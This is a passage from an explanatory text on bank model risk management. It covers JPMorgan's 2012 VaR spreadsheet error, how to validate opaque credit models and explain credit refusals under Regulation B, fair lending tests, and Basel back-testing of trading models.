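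An examiner could not write all of this today. The Federal Reserve now states that not complying with the model risk guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, so the guidance cannot require effective challenge. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC also used that ground in 2012, when it called JPMorgan's management of VaR model risk "an unsafe and unsound banking practice". Examiners could still have acted against the bank under the current text, but they would have had to show that the weakness was unsafe, not just that the validators lacked standing.

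### The spreadsheet error

The new VaR model ran on spreadsheets into which staff entered trading data by hand. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that one formula was wrong. To measure the change in a rate, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the difference by the sum of the two. Hagan had meant it to divide by their average.

The formula applied to estimates of default rates and correlations, but the arithmetic is the same for any rate. Take a credit spread, the extra interest that a risky borrower pays, that moves from 100 to 110. The intended calculation was

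(110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%,

and the spreadsheet's was

(110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change it affected. A VaR model of this kind estimates future losses from the size of past changes, so halving them makes the portfolio look much safer than it is. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the volatility estimate and lowered VaR.

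The formula that halved an input may not explain the whole 50% fall in VaR, because it handled only some of the model's inputs. Hagan had designed the whole model to give lower figures than the old one, so VaR would probably have fallen even if every formula had been right. There were other mistakes too, including errors in the hand-entered data. The model also contained a set of calculations called "West End", which the Model Review Group had not tested and which contributed to the malfunction. In September 2012 the bank introduced a third VaR model, which lowered the results by about 20%. Its design was different, so that figure can't be used to work out how much of the January fall was due to error and how much was intended, but it suggests that a model could produce lower VaR without the faulty formula.

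There is also reason to be careful with the bank's account of its own failure. As Fortune (2013) reported, the task force wrote that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, should have better tested what his executives told him, but also commended him for responding "forcefully". The board's own review found little fault with the board. The formula error is believable because the bank had nothing to gain by inventing an embarrassing mistake. But a spreadsheet accident is a more comfortable explanation for the bank than a deliberate effort to lower measured risk, and the Senate's evidence for that effort does not depend on the formula.

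### Which condition failed

The bank's reviewers were competent in some respects. The Model Review Group had found enough wrong with 40 models to disapprove them, and it had asked about the new VaR model's operation and implementation before approving it. Quantitative Research gave a sound warning and explained it correctly. But the validators let an untested component through and did not know enough about how the bank ran its models. The faulty formula was ordinary arithmetic rather than an opaque model, so someone could have caught the error by recalculating a few rows by hand.

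The validators lacked influence. Developers could ignore a request for documents for years and keep using their model, and the bank kept running the 40 models the group had disapproved. The validators had something close to a veto on paper, but it seems that nobody had to formally overrule them. A rule about who may overrule a validator does little if the business can simply ignore the validator, so a bank may need to enforce the veto in its software, for example by blocking any model without current approval from sending figures to the risk reports.

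The evidence on incentives is more mixed. The published findings do not show that anyone in the Model Review Group stood to gain from the approval. But the task force found that some risk managers inside the Chief Investment Office did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. Weiland's reaction to the $6.3 billion estimate fits that finding, though he may also have sincerely believed the number was absurd.

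The validators arguably share the blame, because they approved the model and failed to escalate. But people who are repeatedly ignored learn to stop raising problems, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a group is timid or has learned that complaining changes nothing. Better statisticians would not have fixed the problem in either case.

The case gives some support to the 2026 sentence about structure, because JPMorgan had a separate validation group with a formal role in approvals and this did not protect it. Structure still matters, though. An examiner can check a reporting line, a bonus scheme or a rule on overrides before anything goes wrong, whereas the rigour of a review is harder to judge without repeating much of it. And the reviews that led to the 40 disapprovals may have been rigorous.

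Levin concluded instead that regulators should trust banks less with their own models. He wanted more standardised models, and a near-ban on unconventional techniques until the bank had shown its regulator that they were at least as accurate as the old ones. Standard models would make this kind of manipulation harder, but any mistake in the standard would spread to every bank that used it.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate models that substantially lower measured risk. This narrower recommendation seems easier to defend, and banks could apply the same idea themselves. If a new model cuts VaR by more than, say, 20%, the bank could run it alongside the old one for six months and apply the limit to the higher figure. Validators would not need to win an argument with traders during a breach, because the lower figure would not immediately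 benefit the traders. At JPMorgan, the old model would have kept showing a breach throughout February and March, though the office might not have acted on it, given how it treated its other limits.

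## Testing a credit model whose workings cannot be read

A validator can check whether a boosted-tree credit model behaves as a sensible credit model would. Banks compare it with a simpler model, restrict what it can learn, replace it with one people can read, or use a tool that attributes its output to its inputs. Recalculating by hand, which would have exposed the error in JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet, can't show whether a boosted-tree model makes sense. Back-testing would give more direct evidence, but it takes a year for new loans.

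### Comparison with a simpler model

The easiest check is to build an ordinary scorecard from the same loans and see how much the complex model improves on it. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. If the scorecard has an AUC of 0.780 and the boosted trees 0.785, the bank gains very little accuracy by using a model nobody can follow. The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, similarly says that simpler techniques may be more reliable or appropriate where machine learning adds little accuracy.

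Validators can learn more from the applicants on whom the boosted trees and the scorecard disagree. If the two models reach the same decision on 9,400 of 10,000 past applicants, the validator can pull the other 600 files and look for what they have in common. If the boosted trees approve people with old missed payments and high savings, they may have found a real pattern that the scorecard was too crude to capture. If most of the 600 applied through one branch that left the income field blank, the disagreement probably comes from a data error.

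Jung and Bracke (2019) made this kind of comparison for mortgage defaults, on a blog for Bank of England staff. They averaged explanations of thousands of individual cases and found that a simple and a complex model had mostly the same main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate. This offers some reassurance about the complex model, but two models can agree on average and still produce very different results for a particular applicant. If both were trained on the same flawed records, they will also reproduce the same flaw, and comparing them won't reveal it.

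### Limits set before training

A bank can also build common sense into the model, usually with a monotonic constraint, a rule such as "more debt never lowers risk". When the software builds a tree, it tries splits such as "is debt above $20,000?" and estimates the risk on each side. The constraint makes it discard any split that would give the higher-debt side the lower risk, and stops later splits from reversing the order. Every tree then obeys the rule, so their sum does too.

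With this constraint, the model's predicted probability of default can never fall when an applicant's debt rises and everything else stays the same. That holds for every possible applicant, and validators can rarely say as much about an opaque model. They can easily confirm that the developers switched the constraint on by raising the debt of a few thousand applicants, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking that no probability of default falls.

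However, the constraint can cause errors if the belief behind it is wrong. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates a population in which a higher card balance slightly lowers the risk of some people whose credit history is shorter than about 39 months. Sudjianto and Burakov planted this pattern to test their methods, so it is not evidence about real borrowers. But if real borrowers did behave this way, the constraint would force the model to misjudge their risk.

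The constraint also guarantees less in practice than it seems to, because it applies to one input with all the others held fixed, and borrowers rarely change one thing at a time. Someone who takes out a second card and spends on it has more debt, but also has a higher total credit limit and may be using a smaller share of it. The model may well lower its estimate of that person's risk without breaking the rule.

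### Models that people can read

Some machine learning models are legible by design. An explainable boosting machine, for example, learns a separate curve for each input and adds them up:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of default, and b is a constant. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs. A validator can plot every curve and question its shape, for instance if risk jumps at an income of $70,000. The scorecard from the first section works the same way, but with steps instead of curves.

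*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) compares a model of this type with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and describes how to cut the inputs down to 20. The researchers ranked the inputs by importance and kept the top 25. When two were highly correlated, they dropped the lower-ranked one unless it was in the top ten, because removing a top-ten input often made the model worse.

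A readable model can still be misread if some of its inputs largely duplicate each other. If card balance and utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) nearly always rise together, training may put their whole effect into either one's curve or divide it between the two. A flat curve for balance would therefore not mean that balance is irrelevant to default.

Still, the curves are the complete model, whereas an explanation of an opaque model is a separate calculation that may misrepresent it. A bank that can get nearly the same accuracy from a readable model needs a good reason to use an opaque one for lending. The gain in accuracy may be that reason, but the bank should have to measure it.

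### Dividing a score among its inputs

If the bank keeps the opaque model, it can apply an explanation tool afterwards. The most popular tools use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In a credit model the players are the inputs. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest take some substitute value. The formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when j arrives.

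Take a score with two inputs, missed payments and card utilisation, and compare a refused applicant with one who passed. Giving the passing applicant the refused applicant's missed payment costs 20 points. Giving them the high utilisation costs 30. Both together cost 80, because the model treats the combination as especially risky. Then

φ(missed payment) = ½ × 20 + ½ × (80 − 30) = 35

φ(utilisation) = ½ × 30 + ½ × (80 − 20) = 45.

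The shares add up to the full 80 points, as Shapley values always do. The combination of the two inputs accounts for 30 of those points, and the formula gives half to each input. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model requires it.

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly because n inputs form 2ⁿ groups, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for 30. Most tools therefore estimate the average from a sample of groups, or treat related inputs as one.

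### The duty to give reasons

American lenders particularly need such tools. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending, and its 1976 amendments entitle refused applicants to the specific reasons. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the two aims of the duty to give reasons as helping people correct errors or improve their credit, and deterring discrimination by making lenders account for their decisions.

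Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its official interpretation set out what a lender must tell an applicant who is denied credit. The lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulators think more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scorecard can list the factors on which the applicant lost the most points.

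In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons, and that explanations built on an approximation of the model might not be good enough. The CFPB withdrew this circular and a related one in 2025. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the Act and the official interpretation still stand, and that an April 2026 rule changing other parts of Regulation B did not change the notice requirements. As of late 2026, lenders with opaque models have the same duty as before but less official advice about how to meet it.

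Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to explain why a model declined an applicant, and the bank has applied for a patent on it. They group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. The notice sent to the applicant lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving history and utilisation 2 each, so a two-reason notice lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting the utilisation alone would remove all 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure was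 a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

An obvious remedy is to rank each factor by how much the score would improve if that factor alone changed. This fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both would seem harmless and the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation doesn't settle which ranking to use. That seems right, so a validator should know which ranking the bank chose and why.

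### Two reasons for one refusal

The choice of substitute values in v(S) can matter even more, especially when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model deducts 30 points for each standard deviation an applicant is above average on utilisation, and 10 points for each standard deviation above average on recent credit applications. A refused applicant who is one standard deviation above average on utilisation and two above on applications loses 50 points.

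One tool replaces any input it leaves out with the average. It assigns 30 points to utilisation and 20 to applications, so the letter gives utilisation as the main reason.

Another tool replaces a missing input with the value typical of people who share the applicant's other value. Suppose the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. Then people two steps above average on applications are typically 1.6 steps above on utilisation, and people one step above on utilisation are typically 0.8 steps above on applications. Knowing only the applicant's applications, this tool expects a loss of 20 + 30 × 1.6 = 68 points. Knowing only their utilisation, it expects 30 + 10 × 0.8 = 38. The shares are

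φ(utilisation) = ½ × 38 + ½ × (50 − 68) = 10

φ(applications) = ½ × 68 + ½ × (50 − 38) = 40.

The main reason is now the number of applications, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same and neither tool has made an arithmetic error. The tools differ because the averaging tool measures what the model does with each input, while the other tool also counts what can be inferred about one input from another.

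The averaging tool seems the better choice for a refusal letter. If the model did not use applications at all, the other tool would still assign them 24 of the remaining 30 points, and the lender would be citing a factor that played no part in the score. But averaging involves scoring applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with a $16,000 card balance and almost none of their limit in use. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's output for them may not mean much.

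Even a single tool can give different reasons if the bank changes the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov looked at one simulated applicant who had an account more than 90 days overdue and used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. They first compared this applicant with people whose scores put them just inside the pass mark, then with those in the same group whom the model's trees sorted most similarly. The figures are contributions to the gap in log-odds:

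| Part of the credit record | Against applicants who just passed | Against the most similar of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card debt and limits | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap (rounded) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The broader group also used 53% of their card limits on average, so card debt could not explain the gap. Everyone in the closer group had missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card debt became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. In five simulations of 400 refused applicants each, switching the group gave 32% of applicants a different main reason.

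The researchers wrote the simulation, so they could also compare the fitted model with the true risks. The main reason for refusal was the same under both for about 93% of refused applicants, so the model's errors changed it for about 7%. The choice of comparison group changed it more than four times as often.

The 0.40 for age of credit history is also odd. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet a letter based on the broader group could give the length of their credit history as the second reason for refusal. That reason would be accurate, because the simulation treats a long history as a disadvantage for people who use much of their available credit, but it would baffle the applicant.

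Under Regulation B's official interpretation, a lender may explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with, for example, applicants at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. A lender could therefore choose whichever group produces the least awkward reasons. Validators can guard against this by having the bank fix its group in advance, then rerunning a sample of refusals with another group and reporting how many refusal letters would change.

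### How well the tools perform

In 2022 the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University published tests of explanation tools on consumer credit models. They tested products from seven companies and several open-source tools, checking whether the inputs each tool identified for refused applicants mattered to the model's prediction. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered, but none was best on every test, so a bank can't choose one on reputation alone.

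*Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) reports a newer experiment with less encouraging results. Cickovic and Serafino work in the Bank of England's model review division but write in a personal capacity. They created datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so they knew how important each input truly was. The inputs were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20.

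On each dataset, Cickovic and Serafino trained a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many separate trees), a boosted-tree model and a neural network. They then applied four tools: SHAP, the best-known Shapley tool; LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case; partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction moves as one input changes; and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling an input's values reduces accuracy. They compared each tool's ranking of the inputs with the true one and repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

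The rankings matched almost perfectly when the inputs were independent, with agreement close to 1 on a scale where 0 means no relation. With correlated inputs, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Inputs among the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the tools are unreliable on realistic data. The results are serious, but they don't show that the tools are the only problem. The true ranking describes how the data arose, whereas a tool is supposed to describe the model. When inputs are correlated, a model can predict well by using a stand-in for the real cause, and an accurate explanation of that model would include the stand-in.

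One set of rankings in the Bank of England's roundtable slides suggests that two models relied on an unimportant input. For the linear regression, each of the four tools recovered eight or nine of the true top ten inputs. For the random forest and the boosted trees, all four ranked the same input in the top three, although its true rank was 35th. Four different tools are unlikely to make the same mistake about two models by chance. They all assume that inputs are independent, so their agreement isn't proof, but the simpler explanation is that both models relied on that input.

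If a tool shows that a mortgage model relies heavily on the applicant's phone contract, that finding may be accurate about the model without reliably explaining why people default. To write a refusal letter, the lender needs an accurate account of the model. To assess conceptual soundness, the validator should investigate the phone contract's role, perhaps by retraining the model without it, rather than invent a story about phones and thrift.

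*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings of inputs across models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest inputs ranked consistently, but the rankings of those in the middle varied a lot. If a lender uses SHAP to choose the reasons in a refusal letter, the main reason may therefore be more reliable than the third or fourth.

The way developers encode an input can also change how important it appears. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes Ann, a hypothetical 30-year-old applicant who is refused. When the explanation uses the band "under 50" instead of her exact age, age appears less important to her refusal, although the classifier hasn't changed. A lender could exploit this to keep age off its refusal letters, so a validator should check that the explanation uses the same inputs in the same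 form as the model.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs and reporting importance for the group, and examining how outputs respond to structured changes in the inputs. They consider the versions of SHAP that allow for correlation too resource-intensive and fragile for routine use. Changing inputs and running the model again is probably the most dependable check a validator has, because it requires no theory of how to divide a prediction among the inputs. If a tool lists utilisation as the reason for a refusal, the validator can lower utilisation to a realistic level, adjust the balance to match, and see whether the model now approves the application.

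### Testing for discrimination

An explanation of one refusal can't show whether a model discriminates. Even if developers leave out race and sex, the model may still treat groups differently through correlated inputs. US law has traditionally distinguished disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of traits such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms a group without adequate business justification.

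Testing for disparate impact requires outcomes for many applicants but no understanding of the model. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. The lender would have to ask whether a legitimate need explains the gap and whether another model could meet that need with a smaller one. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card as a case that explanation tools would struggle with. In 2019 customers complained that women received lower credit limits than men with similar finances, although sex was not an input. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances had expected the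 same limit, but the bank assessed each person's own income, debts and credit record. The Department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. A good explanation might have prevented much of the suspicion, but the bank's outcomes had to be analysed to establish whether it had discriminated.

The online lender Upstart used a model that considered applicants' education and employment as well as their credit records, and a borrowers' group argued that this could disadvantage Black applicants. In 2020 Upstart agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. In reports published from 2021 to 2024, the monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that had a smaller gap but was somewhat less accurate. The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how to decide whether the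 loss of accuracy was acceptable.

Some invented figures illustrate both positions. Suppose an alternative raises the approval ratio from 0.80 to 0.87 and lowers the AUC from 0.800 to 0.797. If retraining the original model on a different sample of loans would move its AUC by 0.005 anyway, the lender can hardly call the drop meaningful. But if the alternative raises the default rate on $5 billion of loans from 4.0% to 4.1%, the lender will not regard the extra $5 million in defaults every year as noise. A validator can estimate both effects, but how much accuracy a lender should give up is a question of law and policy that can't be settled with better explanation tools.

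Federal rules now put less pressure on lenders to look for alternatives. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B but keeps the ban on disparate treatment. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

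On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn all three changes, according to an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

State law is moving differently. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. New Jersey has also adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact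 rule*). The objection has some force against the search for alternative models, because the lender has to compare outcomes by race to choose between models, even if neither model uses race to score anyone. A bank that lends across several states would still be unwise to stop testing while the courts decide.

### What supervisors accept

Supervisors disagree about how far to rely on explanation tools. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve accepts interpretability measures and benchmarking in place of theory, but it names no tool and sets no standard of reliability. A US bank could therefore cite a SHAP chart as evidence that a model is conceptually sound without having tested SHAP on its own data.

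Six months earlier, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had warned banks about these tools at meetings with 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). In its slides, the PRA cited Cickovic and Serafino's research, then still unpublished, to argue that such tools are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter and how a model behaves. The warning is useful, but it goes further than the experiment supports if some of the rankings judged misleading accurately described models that were themselves misleading.

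The European Central Bank's revised guide to internal models, published in July 2025, addresses the use of machine learning in models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It expects banks to be able to explain machine learning models adequately and to show that their performance justifies their complexity. The performance condition is more useful because a bank can test it by comparing the model with a scorecard using the same data, whereas people can easily disagree about what counts as an adequate explanation.

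Some banks doubt that understanding a model's inner workings is a realistic goal. At roundtables in late 2025, several participants told the Bank of England (2026) that the traditional emphasis on how inputs lead to outputs was not tenable for increasingly complex models. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. They were talking partly about generative AI, where they have a strong case. But a lender choosing among credit models has readable alternatives, and it should not be able to escape the requirement to explain how inputs lead to outputs by choosing a model that can't meet it.

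### Models the bank did not build

When a vendor withholds its code and data, the bank can't set constraints or choose a more readable design. It can still run most of the other tests, because they need only inputs and outputs. A validator can run the records of a few thousand past applicants through the vendor's model, compare its decisions with those of the bank's own scorecard, and examine the disagreements. The validator can also raise one applicant's debt in small steps and check whether the estimated risk ever falls. Without the vendor's settings, though, the validator can't assume a clean result holds beyond the cases tested.

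An exact Shapley calculation for one applicant with 20 inputs requires more than a million scores (2²⁰), and a vendor may charge for each one or limit how many the bank can request. Grouping the inputs into six factors reduces this to 64 scores, but hides which input within a factor made the difference. A bank benefits from agreeing on test access before signing the contract.

Vendors often supply reasons along with the score. The bank should test these too, because it must give applicants accurate reasons even when a vendor built the model. If the vendor gives "too many recent inquiries" as the main reason for a refusal, the validator can remove the inquiries and request a new score. If the score doesn't change, that is a warning sign but not proof of an error, because another factor may trigger the same penalty.

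Training data is harder to check from outside. A vendor may have built its model on borrowers with long credit histories, and a bank that lends mainly to recent immigrants could get consistent, plausible scores that are wrong for most of its customers. But the Federal Reserve allows outside parties to validate the model, and a vendor that refuses to show its data to a bank might show it to an independent specialist under a confidentiality agreement.

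Even a cooperative vendor of generative AI may be unable to provide what a validator needs. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by Wells Fargo employees, calls it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of training data on the scale these models use. The paper suggests that validators first review published research on the underlying model and then test it on the bank's own task, for example by checking its summaries of customers' phone calls for invented facts. The published research may describe an older version than the one the bank is buying, so the bank has to rely mostly on its own tests.

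## Checking trading and fraud models against what happened

A model can behave sensibly in every test and still make inaccurate predictions. A credit model might raise its estimates of default risk when debt rises, agree with a scorecard on most applicants and come with plausible explanations, yet put the chance of default at 1% for borrowers of whom 3% default. Outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with results, can expose this error even if nobody understands the model. The case for trusting a model depends more heavily on that comparison when validators can learn little by reading the model. The Federal Reserve makes a similar point in SR 26-2 about models that rely heavily on expert judgement, saying that comparison with outcomes helps to assess the quality of that judgement.

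Checking a model against what happened works best when the results arrive quickly, cover every case on which the bank used the model, and can't be influenced by anyone with a stake in them. Trading models come fairly close to meeting these conditions, while models that detect money laundering are about as far from meeting them as any a bank uses.

### 250 days of results

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out a back-test for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. The Committee is an international body of bank supervisors, and countries adopt its standards through their own laws. The bank compares its one-day 1% VaR with the profit or loss on each of the last 250 trading days (about a year). A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the VaR or if the bank can't produce one of the figures, so a bank can't avoid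 an exception by losing the data for a bad day.

A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average (250 × 1%), but chance will bring more in some years and fewer in others. If the days are independent and each has a probability p of an exception, then

P(exactly k exceptions) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250.

The Committee treats up to four exceptions as green, meaning no sign of a problem. Five to nine is amber, which could come from a good model or a bad one. Ten or more is red and almost certainly indicates a bad model. The probabilities below follow from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

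| True exception rate | Expected exceptions | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model has five or more exceptions, and so leaves the green zone, in about 11% of years. A model with a 2% exception rate, twice the proper rate, stays in the green zone in about 44% of years. Moving the boundary makes one of these errors less common and the other more common. If amber began at seven exceptions, a correct model would leave the green zone in 1.4% of years, but the model with the 2% rate would stay there in 76%. The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark and encourages supervisors to ask for more information about a model in the amber zone before they act.

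A longer record helps only partly. Over 500 days, the Committee's method would start the amber zone at nine exceptions, and a model with a 2% exception rate would still pass about a third of the time. By then the bank may well have changed the model or the portfolio.

Large errors show up much faster. Suppose a bank halves its VaR when the old figure was right. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the new figure on about 12% of days, and the bank can expect its tenth exception after about four months. An attentive validator would worry after two months. But JPMorgan's traders tripled their portfolio in three months, so even a statistically strong back-test can come too late to limit the damage.

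Exceptions also raise the amount of capital the bank must hold. The Committee multiplies the capital figure from the model by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 after five exceptions, and by 2.00 after ten. It chose 1.70 because five exceptions in 250 days suggest a 2% exception rate, and with normally distributed results the 1% VaR is about 1.13 times the 2% VaR. The Committee raised the multipliers partly because real markets produce more extreme losses than a normal distribution does.

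But these multipliers would not deter a bank from understating its risk badly. If a bank halved the figure to which the multiplier applies and went straight into the red zone, it would need

0.5 × 2.00 / 1.50 = 67%

of the capital it needed before. The stronger deterrent is the supervisor's power to forbid the use of the model.

### Which losses to count

A VaR figure describes the positions a bank holds at the close of business, but traders keep trading the next day. Suppose a desk has a VaR of $10 million and its overnight positions lose $12 million. If its traders make $3 million on new trades during the day, the desk reports a loss of $9 million, which is below its VaR and so doesn't count as an exception. The Basel Committee has banks calculate both the actual result and a hypothetical one that assumes nobody traded, then use whichever gives more exceptions over the year. Banks must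 leave fees out of both, because steady fee income would hide some of the losses.

An ordinary back-test records only whether each loss exceeded the limit, so most days provide almost no information. The Committee's profit and loss attribution test uses the size of every gain and loss. Each day, the bank revalues the previous evening's positions twice, once with the risk model's pricing and once with the pricing behind the desk's reported profits. If the risk model leaves out something that moves those profits, the two series will diverge even in a year without a large loss.

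A desk passes if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk must calculate its capital with the standard formula. This test suits opaque models because it needs only their output. However, it checks only how the model prices today's market moves, and a model could do that well while underestimating how large tomorrow's moves might be. The back-test for single desks checks for such underestimates, but it is lenient. A desk can have 12 exceptions to its 1% VaR in a year, nearly five times the expected number, before it loses the use of its model.

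All of these tests assume that the reported profits and losses are right, but at JPMorgan they were wrong. According to Levin's letter for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the bank first reported that the credit portfolio lost $719 million in the first quarter of 2012. Months later it decided that its London traders had overvalued their positions and raised the loss by $660 million. A loss that traders conceal like this can't appear as an exception, so someone independent of the desk has to check the desk's prices before a validator relies on them.

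### JPMorgan's year without an exception

JPMorgan's staff had argued that the old VaR model overstated risk because no daily loss in a year had exceeded its figure. Patrick Hagan, who built the replacement, told Senate investigators that there should have been at least five such losses in every 100 days.

As evidence about that year, the argument was good. A correct 5% VaR should have 12 or 13 exceptions in 250 trading days. If the days are independent, the chance of none is

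0.95^250 = 0.0000027,

or about 3 in a million. Real trading days are not fully independent, because markets go through calm and turbulent periods, and a long calm period makes a clean year likelier than this. It would take a lot of dependence to make the result unremarkable, though.

Levin's letter says Hagan described the figure as coming from the bank's "regulatory" VaR model. That should have mattered to a validator, because the bank used a 1% VaR for its regulators and a 5% VaR for managing risk internally. If the year without exceptions was measured against the 1% VaR, it proved very little, because even a correct 1% VaR has no exceptions in 8.1% of years.

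If the figure was 5%, the clean year showed that VaR was too high but not by how much. If results were normally distributed, a VaR that needed to be cut by 35% would have a clean year 24% of the time, and a VaR that needed to be cut by 50% would have a clean year 88% of the time. The office could reasonably have used this evidence to argue for a lower VaR, but not for any particular reduction.

The more serious weakness was that the clean year came from a different portfolio. A VaR model has to estimate how positions will move together. It may overstate the risk of one mix of trades and understate that of another, for instance by assuming two positions will offset each other when they won't. In early 2012 the traders were buying huge positions meant to offset the ones they already had, so the portfolio's risk depended more and more on whether the positions would actually offset each other.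 The portfolio's size mattered too, because one-day VaR assumes the bank's own trades don't affect market prices, and selling out of $157 billion of contracts will move prices.

When the investigators charted the two models side by side, they found that the old one had estimated the risk much more accurately. The validators could not have seen that chart in January, but they could have asked for both models' estimates on the current portfolio and on the one the traders planned to build. Those estimates would have been more useful for the decision than the previous year's record was.

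### Fewer desks with their own models

Levin wanted regulators to rely less on banks' own models, and the rules on trading risk have since moved in that direction. On 19 March 2026, the US agencies proposed new capital rules for the largest banks and those with significant trading (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). A standard formula would become the default for trading risk. A bank could use its own models only with supervisory approval, and only on desks where the models proved robust, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher.

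The proposal also replaces VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital, according to *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, a summary by another law firm, Fox Rothschild. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed a VaR threshold, so it reflects how bad the worst days are, which VaR does not. But a bank has only a handful of such days each year to check the average against. The Basel Committee's back-test still uses VaR.

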